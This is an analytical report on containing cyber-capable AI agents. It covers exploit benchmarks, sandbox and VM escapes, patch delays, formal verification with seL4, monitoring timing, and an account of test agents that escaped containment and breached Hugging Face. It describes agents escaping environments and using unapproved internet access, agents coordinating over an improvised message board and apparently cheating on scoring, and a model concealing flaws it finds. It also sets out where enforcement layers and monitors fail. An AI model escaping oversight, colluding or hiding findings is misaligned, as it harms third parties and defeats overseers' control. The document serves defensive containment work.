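*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven AI models on 898 flaws that had affected real software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel, and 185 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each task, the researchers gave an agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggered it. The agent had to write an exploit, a working attack that used the flaw to run code without permission and retrieve a secret value. A second AI model then checked that the agent had used the intended flaw.

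Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task. In the main test, the researchers switched off standard defences, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. They then repeated the tasks that an agent had solved, this time with the defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All tasks (898) | All tasks, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
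| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |

The kernel results are the most relevant to containment, because containers and most virtual machines depend on the kernel. GPT-5.5 exploited 11% of the kernel flaws with the defences off and 4% with them on. If *q* were 4%, an enforcement layer with 20 flaws would have a 44% chance of surviving one attempt. But 4% is a poor estimate of *q*, because the researchers told the agent where the flaw was, which raises the figure, and gave it only one short attempt, which lowers it.

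The strongest model, Mythos Preview, benefited greatly from more time. When Wang and colleagues gave it six hours per task, it solved 204 tasks and was still making progress at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first half hour. A time limit that contains a weaker agent may therefore do little to contain a stronger one.

Attempts were also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per success once the failures are included. Its tests ran with OpenAI's safety filters off. With the filters on and ordinary prompts, none of its attempts made any progress, but a structural control can't rely on such filters.

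Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have had about 21 in common, which shows that some flaws are much easier than others. Each model also solved some tasks that the other didn't, so an operator that tests its enforcement layer with only one model could miss flaws that another would find.

By July 2026, at least one OpenAI model had solved 700 of the 898 tasks (78%), leaving 198 that none had ever solved. Because the 700 combines results across models, it isn't comparable to the 120 that GPT-5.5 alone had solved in May, and the almost sixfold difference doesn't measure improvement over those two months.

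The figure of 120 is for one model with one attempt per task, while the 700 combines every OpenAI model and every attempt. A fairer comparison for the 700 is the 239 tasks that at least one model solved in any of Wang and colleagues' runs, including the six-hour ones. OpenAI's version of the test also counted any correct answer, without checking whether the agent had used the intended flaw. Under that rule, GPT-5.5 would have scored 210 in May instead of 120. Some of OpenAI's correct answers may not have come from exploits, because agents had found ways to cheat.

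Agents improved over those months, but these numbers aren't enough to calculate by how much. The 198 unsolved tasks also don't mark a limit on what agents can do, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and Wang and colleagues didn't have a known solution for every task.

ExploitGym gives agents a known flaw, but an agent trying to defeat an enforcement layer may have to find its own. The security company Irregular tests this ability more directly by giving models a goal and current software and hardware with no planted flaw. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some challenges can be solved with known flaws, but GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system.

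In the same tests, neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) nevertheless rates the model's cyber capability "Critical", the company's highest rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The test results and the rating are compatible because a system can be well protected by ordinary standards and still have far more flaws than a fully hardened one.

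It is no longer safe to assume that an insider can't find a zero-day when that insider is one of the strongest AI agents of late 2026. The assumption is still reasonable for most employees and may hold for weaker models. Whether a boundary contains the strongest agents depends on how many flaws it has and how hard those flaws are to find.

### Tests of isolation

The tester Schneier quoted works for the security company Trail of Bits. In August 2026, according to the company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine but not from a minimal one.

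The minimal machine used Firecracker, and the flaw-count model gives a rough idea of why it might do better. According to figures from 2020, KVM and QEMU together have about nine times as many lines of code as KVM and Firecracker. If flaws are proportional to code and the larger pair has 20, the smaller pair has about 2. At a *q* of 10%, the larger pair has a 12% chance of holding, compared with 81% for the smaller pair. This estimate leaves out the rest of the Linux kernel, which both pairs need, and ignores differences in how carefully the programmers worked. There was also only one test, and the tester thought the agent might have succeeded against Firecracker with more time.

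According to the Anderson panel, a company can conclude almost nothing from a failed attack. If a team of testers can't break into a system, its security is still unknown, because the testers may have lacked skill. When they do find flaws, correcting them doesn't show that there are no others.

As Anderson argued, a failed attack can't prove a system secure, but it can be good evidence if the attacker is strong. Suppose a company thinks its enforcement layer is equally likely to have 1 flaw or 20. If an attacker with a 1% chance of finding each flaw fails, the probability of 20 flaws falls only from 50% to 45%, because this attacker would usually fail even if there were 20. If the attacker has a 10% chance of finding each flaw, the probability falls to 12%. More capable agents therefore make tests of a boundary more informative, even though they also make the boundary less safe.

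An operator can have an agent attack the enforcement layer before relying on the layer to contain it. Because a model tends to find the same easy flaws each time, fixing those flaws should help most against that model. OpenAI has said it is investing in using its models to test its isolation continuously. However, a model trying to escape might not report every flaw it found, and the operator would have to repeat the search for each stronger model.

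The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that agents escaped from containers in many of its benchmark's 18 scenarios, but not the hardest. They always used publicly known weaknesses, so they didn't need a zero-day. An operator that had set up its containers properly and installed every available fix would have been much safer, though fixes can take a long time to arrive.

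### The delay before a fix is installed

When programmers publish a fix for a flaw in open-source software, anyone can compare the new code with the old to see where the flaw was and often what was wrong. During the patch delay, which is the time between the fix's publication and its installation by an operator, the operator's systems still have the flaw and an attacker can learn where to look.

Changes to Linux reach most companies after a delay, partly because companies don't get Linux directly from the programmers who write it. They use a distribution, a packaged version whose maintainers choose which changes to include, adapt them if necessary, and test the result. A company may then run its own tests and wait for a convenient time to restart its machines.

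The ExploitBench benchmark measures how well a model can use this period. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a version of V8 with a known flaw, together with the published fix, and has to build an exploit. In May 2026, Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 program for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model with the same set-up did so for any of them. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

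Models can also work much faster than most companies install fixes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the two best models' successful attempts took less than an hour on average. The agents in those tests started with an input that triggered the flaw, and an agent that had only the fix might need longer. But if a company took a month to install the fix, an agent would still have time for hundreds of attempts.

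Suppose developers publish 12 fixes a year, at random times, for flaws in a company's enforcement layer. If the company takes 30 days to install each fix, it has on average 12 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1 published flaw open at any time, and the chance that at least one is open on a given day is about 63%. If it takes 3 days, the chance falls to about 9%. In the flaw-count model, a published flaw has a much higher *q* than an unknown one, so a single open published flaw could matter more than 20 unknown ones.

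A company can't control all of the delay in getting fixes. Trail of Bits found that an older version of Debian, which still receives security updates, lacked some fixes that the software's original developers had already published. Companies often choose such versions because they change slowly and rarely break. Trail of Bits now considers rapid updates a requirement for containing capable agents.

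Some of the missing fixes had no security label. Programmers correct many errors without realising that an attacker could exploit them, and maintainers who look only for security fixes leave these corrections out. A person would struggle to read every change to a project as large as Linux and notice which ones matter, but an agent can do this quickly and at low cost. An operator can install ordinary corrections as promptly as security fixes, or use its own agents to search for the important ones.

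Installing every update quickly is also risky, because a rushed update can introduce new flaws or stop the enforcement layer from working, and an attacker who can tamper with updates would reach every machine sooner. A company could instead suspend its agents whenever a fix for the enforcement layer is released, and restart them once the fix is installed. With 12 fixes a year and 3 days for each, the agents would be idle for up to 36 days a year. If the company could test and install each fix in an hour, the agents would be idle for about half a day a year. Suspending the agents protects against a flaw once its fix is public, but not against an agent that finds the flaw before then.

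## Small and formally verified enforcement layers

In the flaw-count model, a boundary with no flaws holds no matter how skilled the agent is. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets a precise specification. It can rule out whole classes of flaws, whereas testing can't show that a program has none. If the critical part of an enforcement layer is small enough to verify, the objection about zero-days is much weaker.

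The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the part of an operating system that needs full control of the hardware. Everything else, including the drivers for disks and network cards, runs as an ordinary program that the microkernel confines. The first verified version of seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

### From specification to proof

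*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel does, but not how. For instance, it requires that memory given to a program lie entirely within free memory and overlap nothing else. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team first wrote it as a working prototype in Haskell, and a tool translated it for Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. The third level is the C code, in which the programmers rewrote the kernel by hand to make it fast.

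| Level | Original code | Size in Isabelle | Proof that it matches the level above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | None | 4,900 lines | None needed |
| Executable specification | 5,700 lines of Haskell | 13,000 lines | 110,000 lines |
| Implementation | 8,700 lines of C | 15,000 lines | 55,000 lines |

The proof shows that each level refines the one above, which means that the lower level can do only what the higher level permits. Let *R* be a relation that pairs each state *s* of the lower level with a matching state *σ* of the higher one. The team proved that for every step *s* → *s*′ from a matched pair, there is a step *σ* → *σ*′ such that

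*R*(*s*′, *σ*′).

Two levels that start in matching states therefore stay matched. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification forbids.

The proof assumes almost nothing about the programs running on the kernel. It allows for a program changing any memory it can access, in any way and at any time, so it covers malicious programs too. The theorem applies regardless of an agent's speed or creativity. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or subvert it with malformed data.

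The work also showed how much ordinary testing can miss. Student projects and adapting the kernel to another type of processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main verification effort began. Verification found another 144, nine-tenths of the known total. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos, but could still have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. The kernel was new, and older software may have fewer undetected defects.

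### From a correct kernel to a confined agent

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification permits something harmful. Klein and colleagues accept this but note that their specification is a third the size of the C code and easier to reason about. Researchers later proved security properties of the specification itself.

These proofs concern capabilities, tokens that each refer to an object and list what the holder may do with it. A program can't use an object without a capability for it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes the main results. *Authority confinement* means that no component gains more authority than the system's access policy predicts. *Integrity* means that no component can change data unless the policy allows it. A third proof, which requires a stricter configuration, covers *confidentiality*,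 which means that no component can learn about another without permission.

Suppose a company runs its maintenance agent in a virtual machine on seL4. The virtual machine's only capability for anything outside itself lets it send messages to the schema checker. The agent can therefore directly change only its own partition, the checker's message buffer and whether the checker is waiting for a message. This remains true if the agent takes over the software that runs its virtual machine, because seL4 confines that software too. In an ordinary design, taking over that software might give the agent control of the host.

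The checker still has to read the agent's messages, and a flaw in the checker could let the agent misuse the checker's capabilities. The kernel's proof doesn't cover such flaws, so the company would need to verify the checker separately or keep it very simple. The proof also doesn't cover a well-formed proposal that weakens the login system.

### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the guarantees hold. The table adds the system's configuration, which the kernel can't choose for its users.

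| Assumption | How containment could fail |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as the model describes | A faulty chip changes the kernel's memory |
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct | An error occurs as a program enters or leaves the kernel |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor uses outdated access permissions |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code set up the kernel correctly | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
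| Devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory | An agent that controls a network card uses it to change the kernel |
| The configuration grants the right capabilities | The agent receives access that nobody meant to give it |
| The model includes every channel that carries information | Secrets leak through timing |

An agent can't attack the boot code directly if that code finishes before the agent starts. Devices are a more immediate concern because many can write to memory without going through the processor. A company can verify these devices' drivers or use hardware that restricts which memory each device can reach.

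Configuration is easy to get wrong, since even a drone's computer may need tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. seL4's developers built a tool that takes a diagram of the components and their connections and generates both the configuration and a proof that it matches the diagram. They also proved that a precise model of the program that sets up the system follows the configuration, but they did not prove this for the program's actual code.

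The assumptions also vary between computers. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, which turns C into processor instructions, worked correctly. On some processors, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But the seL4 project cautions that some properties are unavailable on some platforms and configurations. In 2018, the full set of proofs covered only ARMv7 processors, although the kernel also ran on the x64 processors common in servers. A company that installs seL4 on a server that the proofs don't cover still gets a small kernel with a good history, but it can't rely on the proofs.

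There is some evidence that flaws in verified software are mainly in the parts the proof doesn't cover. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests of C compilers that found 325 bugs, including a few in the verified compiler CompCert. CompCert's bugs were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time spent on testing found no errors in the verified middle of the compiler, where every other compiler tested had some. Both an agent trying to get past seL4 and the people defending it should therefore concentrate on the assumptions behind its proof.

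### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two kinds of attack, Spectre and Meltdown, that together affected most processors then in use. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work can change what is in the cache, a small, fast memory, and a program can detect this change by timing its own operations. Meltdown allowed a program to learn the contents of the kernel's memory this way. Spectre caused another program to leak its own secret data in a similar way.

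The processors carried out their documented instructions correctly, but the usual description of a processor left out the side effects of discarded work. Even a valid proof based on that description therefore could not rule out the leak.

seL4's developers openly acknowledge this limit. Their confidentiality proof assumes that the hardware model includes every relevant channel, and they say they know this is false. The proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing. The assumption doesn't affect the proofs of integrity and correct operation, so a timing leak doesn't by itself let an agent change anything outside its partition. Other hardware faults could. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program disturbs memory next to its own, which breaks the assumption that memory keeps its contents.

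A leak can still lead to a loss of control if the agent learns a password or access key. The simplest protection is to keep secrets off any physical machine that runs the agent, not only out of its container or virtual machine. Running the agent on a separate computer costs more but removes most of the channels through which secrets could leak.

### The HACMS tests

From 2012 to 2017, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which tested whether verified software could withstand skilled attackers. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two people. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the program, describe the attackers as professional testers with full access to the design documents and source code.

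| Test | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Six weeks and all source code | They found serious flaws in every vehicle and took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, phase 1 | Six weeks and all source code | They couldn't break in remotely |
| Quadcopter and helicopter, phase 2 | The same, plus full control of one partition | They couldn't leave the partition or disrupt the vehicles |
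| Helicopter flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB stick on board | They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect safe flight |

In the first phase, the developers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines written in safer languages. They proved that the new software would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials.

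The phase 2 test most closely resembles containing an agent. The developers put the vehicle's critical software in one seL4 partition and an ordinary Linux system running the camera software in another. They gave the attackers administrator rights over Linux. An AI agent would be in the same position after taking complete control of its virtual machine. In one test, the attackers destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in the air, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

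Most of the software on these vehicles had no proof of full correctness. Boeing's engineers first moved the helicopter's existing mission software into a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into isolated parts and rewrote the critical ones. A company could do the same with its agent system, leaving the agent's tools on unverified Linux and rewriting the schema checker, the recorder and the component that holds the access keys.

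Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the attackers' own account, credits the developers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained at the end. On one aircraft, the attackers got around the geofence, a limit on where it could fly, because the specification didn't match what its designers intended. They also made a ground vehicle hit obstacles by exploiting its software's poor model of how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the program. Some weaknesses arose because users who weren't experts in the verification tools expected guarantees that the tools didn't provide.

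These findings don't contradict the results for the partitions, because a partition can hold while the software outside it follows a bad rule. The equivalent mistake for an agent would be a policy that is enforced correctly but permits something it shouldn't.

The tests also excluded hardware attacks, and the attackers were people who had six weeks and worked several years before agents could find zero-days. Their failure to break an unverified boundary would be weak evidence that it could hold against a 2026 agent. It is stronger evidence here because the proof already covers the kernel's code, and the tests checked whether the proof's assumptions and the kernel's configuration were sound on a real machine.

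### Whether containment is mathematically impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no verified boundary can completely solve the problem. They start by imagining a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always correctly decides whether running any program *R* on any input *D* will harm people.

For any program *T* and input *I*, we can build a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, with no access to the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if *T* eventually stops. If Harm could tell whether any given program harms people, it could therefore also tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program, so Harm can't exist. In technical terms, whether a program harms people is undecidable.

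Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is sound, but its conclusion depends on an unusual definition of containment. They call a machine containable if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A company that disconnected its agent from everything would fail this test because it would also block harmless actions. Most people would say the company had contained the agent but made it useless.

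*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes a different objection. Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops, but engineers need answers only about particular programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Klein and colleagues, for example, proved that every call to their seL4 kernel stops.

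CSER's researchers add that developers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This is less helpful for a maintenance agent, which has to write and run programs. A boundary around the agent doesn't need this restriction, because it can enforce a limit without predicting what the agent will do.

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that watch a program and stop it just before it breaks a rule. For example, a rule might forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, block the next attempt to send. Enforcing the rule doesn't require knowing why the program is sending a message or what it would do afterwards.

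*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares such monitors with procedures that judge a program before it runs. One of its examples forbids writing to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. By the same reasoning as for Harm, no procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write there. A monitor only has to check whether the cell's number is below 512 each time the program tries to write. A team can prove that this check is correct and that every write passes through it, even though the program's future behaviour is undecidable.

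In a formally verified enforcement layer, the verified program is the kernel, which is small and fixed, while the agent can be any program at all. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss formal verification for superintelligence because it works only for restricted programs and inputs. That would be a strong objection if the agent were the program being verified.

Schneider shows that a monitor can enforce only rules whose violation becomes certain after a finite number of steps. Access rules meet this condition, but a ban on leaking information doesn't, because whether one run reveals a secret depends on what the program would have done if the secret had been different. A monitor can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.

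A monitor must also be able to observe the event it forbids. It can observe a write to cell 40, but it has no corresponding signal for "harms a person". Undecidability therefore matters most for the free-text field in the maintenance agent's schema. No checker can perfectly separate harmful code from harmless code, so any checker must sometimes accept harmful code, reject harmless code or fail to decide.

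*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argues that developers could assemble aligned models from operations already proved to be aligned. This would require a formal definition of aligned behaviour, whereas a proof that a boundary holds needs only a list of what the agent may access.

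### The cost of proof and what AI changes

seL4's design and code took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Roughly 9 of those went into tools and methods that others could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof would fill about 3,500 printed pages. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would need 6 person-years of proof.

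At that rate, a proof would take about 0.7 person-years per thousand lines of C. Firecracker's 50,000 lines would need 34 person-years, KVM's 120,000 would need 83, and the whole Linux kernel would need about 30,000. These estimates are probably too low, because the facts a proof relies on have to hold throughout a kernel, so each new feature can create work elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues also advise against verifying existing code, because its authors didn't write it with a proof in mind.

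Other verified programs suggest that a company could assemble part of an enforcement layer from small pieces. These figures come from Fisher and colleagues' survey:

| Verified program | Possible use | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiKOS hypervisor | Running virtual machines | 2,000 lines | 18,500 lines | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt | Checking that browser code stays in its sandbox | 100 lines | 10,000 lines | Under 2 person-years |
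| SHA-256 and HMAC | Fingerprints for a ledger | 407 lines | 14,400 lines | Not reported |

All three were research prototypes with limited features, and verified parts don't automatically make a verified whole.

Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work. Adding a simple, independent request to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. A more fundamental change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again. This favours a kernel that rarely changes. If a company responds to a hardware flaw with a quick software change, it loses the proof until it can repair it.

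AI could greatly reduce this work. Models now write machine-checked proofs of difficult mathematical theorems, and much of the work on seL4 might suit them. Its developers had to find and prove more than 150 facts that remain true whatever the kernel does, which took 80% of the effort in the first stage. If AI reduced human labour by nine-tenths, verifying Firecracker would take 3.4 person-years instead of 34, but Linux would still take 3,000, so operators would still have to choose small enforcement layers.

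A company doesn't have to trust the model that writes a proof. According to seL4's developers, computers are very good at checking proofs, and a small separate program can recheck Isabelle's proofs. A hostile model could waste the company's time with bad proofs, but the checker would reject them.

People would still have to check that the theorem is the one they want. If the same model writes the specification, it could leave out a restriction and then validly prove the weaker claim. Specifications can also be wrong by accident, as happened in HACMS. An agent that finds flaws in software might also find one in the proof checker, which is a good reason to use two independent checkers. The hardest work for people would shift from writing 165,000 lines of proof to reviewing 4,900 lines of specification and the assumptions about hardware.

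### Who gains from finding flaws with AI

Most enforcement layers will remain unverified for some time, so their operators will have to find and fix flaws before an agent finds them. They can use the same models as attackers. They also have advantages such as complete source code, permission to run as many tests as they like, and the ability to remove a flaw permanently, but an agent needs only one flaw that they missed.

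Using a model stronger than the agent can leave a defender with far fewer exploitable flaws, but still leave many. In the ExploitGym tests, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, with 91 in common. If a defender had used Mythos Preview and fixed every flaw it could exploit, GPT-5.5 could still have exploited 120 − 91 = 29. With the roles reversed, Mythos Preview could still have exploited 157 − 91 = 66, more than twice as many.

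Companies that run open-weight models, which anyone can download, are in the best position. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that these models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. A company could therefore test its boundary with a closed model that is stronger than the agent it plans to contain. If the search for flaws took one month and installing the fixes took two, a six-month lead would leave three months, but waiting half a year for the fixes to arrive through a slow Linux distribution would use up the whole lead.

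The company also needs permission to use the stronger model in this way. Safety filters like those on GPT-5.5, or a restricted release like Mythos Preview's, can prevent such use. Defenders without special access may have to test with a weaker model, which shortens their lead.

A customer that runs the best closed model available has no stronger public model to test with, so it depends on specialist testers or on the developer, which may have a stronger model in-house.

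A laboratory containing its newest model is in the hardest position. Its previous model is weaker, and a competitor's best may be no stronger. The laboratory can ask the new model to attack its own enclosure, but only inside an enclosure it hasn't yet tested against that model. It can also give an older model much more time and computing power, or give it source code that the new model can't see. These measures may narrow the gap in ability, but nobody can be sure by how much.

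Such a laboratory therefore has the most to gain from formal verification. The value of searching for flaws depends on how good the searcher is at finding them compared with the agent, whereas a valid proof covers every agent, including ones that don't exist yet. The laboratory could run its newest model on dedicated machines with a verified kernel and very few connections, and use its staff and older models to examine the hardware, the configuration and the remaining unverified code. Training a frontier model this way would be much harder than running one, because training uses thousands of chips whose drivers and network software are far larger than seL4.

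## Detecting and stopping an agent in time

Most companies will have to rely on enforcement layers that nobody has proved correct, and some of those layers will fail. A layer that takes an agent a long time to defeat can still prevent harm if someone notices the attempt and stops the agent before it gets through.

### Delay, detection and response

The security writer Winn Schwartau explains the idea with a robbery at a jewellery shop. The robbers smash the window, and an alarm goes off about a second later. The police need 20 seconds to assess the call, another 20 to contact a patrol car, and one to four minutes to drive there. The window doesn't slow the robbers down, so they count on having about two minutes to take what they want. If the window could withstand a hammer for five minutes, the police would probably arrive before they got in.

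Let *P* be the time an attacker needs to get through the protection, *D* the time until someone detects the attack, and *R* the time from detection until someone stops it. Schwartau's condition for a secure system is

*P* > *D* + *R*.

If the condition fails, the attacker has a period of *D* + *R* − *P* to do damage without interference. Schwartau calls his approach time-based security. In an article for Times Higher Education in 2000, he advised defenders to concentrate on faster detection and reaction, because they can measure both but not protection. His advice applies well to AI agents, since nobody knows how long a virtual machine would hold a model that doesn't exist yet.

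Suppose a skilled employee would need 240 hours to break out of the environment that contains the company's maintenance agent. Monitoring software detects an attempt after 48 hours, and the security staff need another 24 hours to investigate and cut off access, so they stop the employee after 72 hours, with 168 hours to spare. An agent that works ten times as fast would get out in 24 hours, one day before the software detects the attempt and two days before the staff can cut off access.

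For an agent *k* times as fast as the employee, the condition becomes *P*/*k* > *D* + *R*, or

*k* < *P* / (*D* + *R*) = 240 / 72 ≈ 3.3.

The table compares this defence with one that detects and stops an attempt within 90 minutes.

| Speed compared with the employee | Time to get out | If the defence takes 72 hours | If the defence takes 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 240 hours | 168 hours to spare | 238.5 hours to spare |
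| 3× | 80 hours | 8 hours to spare | 78.5 hours to spare |
| 10× | 24 hours | 48 hours too late | 22.5 hours to spare |
| 100× | 2.4 hours | 69.6 hours too late | 54 minutes to spare |
| 1,000× | 14 minutes | 71.8 hours too late | 76 minutes too late |

Faster response alone would not let the 72-hour defence stop the agent that needs 24 hours, because the alarm would come a day too late even if staff could cut off access instantly.

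### Lessons from guarding buildings

People who protect buildings made this comparison before Schwartau wrote about computers. In *Intrusion Detection Misconception*, Betts (1990) points out that a detector gives no protection by itself. A designer first has to work out how long the guards need to respond, and then check that the walls, doors and safes delay an intruder at least that long.

The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* adds up the time an intruder needs to get through each barrier and move between barriers, but only from the moment a sensor first detects the intruder. A fence that takes ten minutes to cut adds nothing to the total if the first sensor is behind it.

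This rule makes defence harder against AI agents than against burglars, because an agent can do much of its preparation without doing anything unusual. A maintenance agent reads code all day, and some of that code may be part of the enforcement layer. Suppose the employee spends 230 of the 240 hours studying code and only the last 10 on actions a monitor could notice. The barrier then provides 10 hours of useful delay, and the 72-hour defence fails even against the employee. A company can improve its chances by placing alarms, such as a fake access key that no honest task requires, where an attacker is likely to go early.

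The times also vary from one attempt to the next. In the 1970s, Harold Bennett of Sandia Laboratories developed a way to take account of this, called Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI). Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, combined detection, assessment, communication, delay and response into a single probability that a user could work out on a programmable calculator. For one sensor, the method described in the textbook appendix *EASI Model* amounts to

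chance of interruption = chance of detection × chance that the alarm reaches the responders × chance that they then arrive in time.

Suppose a monitor has a 90% chance of detecting an attempt and a 95% chance of getting the alarm to the right person. After detection, the agent needs 30 hours on average to finish, and the staff need 24 hours on average to stop it. If both times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, the staff stop the agent in time in about 70% of cases. The overall chance of stopping it is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 60%, even though the average times satisfy Schwartau's condition. For the staff to have a 95% chance of stopping the agent in time once alerted, it would have to need about 52 hours on average to finish, more than twice their average response time.

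Guards who arrive in time can still lose the fight, so Sandia's training material *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2007) treats the probability of neutralising an intruder as a separate measure. For an AI agent, the equivalent risk is that someone orders a shutdown but it fails or leaves some copies of the agent running.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in cybersecurity tests left the environment meant to contain them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows when its staff had a chance to intervene.

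| Date in 2026 | What the defenders noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some unapproved internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July 5 response |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
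| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of a shared service, and responders found signs of an intrusion | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 11 | OpenAI reports no alert as the compromise of Hugging Face began | Testing continued |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
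| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach | It told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running |

From the restart on July 7 until July 19, the main problem was detection. OpenAI later calculated that the agents breached Hugging Face a little over 30 hours after leaving their environment. The alert came more than eight days after the breach, which makes *D* about 230 hours, and responders took another five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Even an immediate response to the alert would have been too late to prevent the breach. OpenAI's report also dates some unapproved internet access to July 8, which would give the defenders about three days instead of 30 hours, still far less than they needed.

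Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack when it announced the breach, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible. OpenAI's alert concerned activity on its internal systems. Responders connected this activity to the intrusion after they found Hugging Face credentials in the material they were investigating.

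The problem with the earlier warnings was mostly that staff failed to understand or act on them. On June 27, the security tool raised an alert, and the responders correctly traced the activity to a test. They had two weeks to act before the compromise of Hugging Face began, and in July they stopped the tests less than six hours after an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the June 27 alert and the late-May observation among several warning signs that the company "missed and failed to act on". The staff may have found the activity easier to dismiss because the test required agents to attack software.

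OpenAI's response on July 5 was fast but too narrow. Within about a day, it had taken the damaged service offline, blocked the flaw it had found and brought a rebuilt version online. But the leaders in charge did not realise the significance of agents communicating with one another, and they let the tests resume without dealing with the agents' behaviour. In Bennett's model, the late-May observation failed at communication, because it did not reach the people who could have used it.

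Stopping the test on June 27 would have given OpenAI time to connect the alert with what its other team had seen in May. It might not have prevented the later breach, since the same model could have found another way out in a later test. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The incident therefore only partly supports the claim that agents are too fast for controls designed around people. In July, the agents reached Hugging Face long before OpenAI's monitoring caught up with them, and better sensors would have helped. In June, people had enough time but made the wrong decision, so that failure called for a rule about when staff must stop a test.

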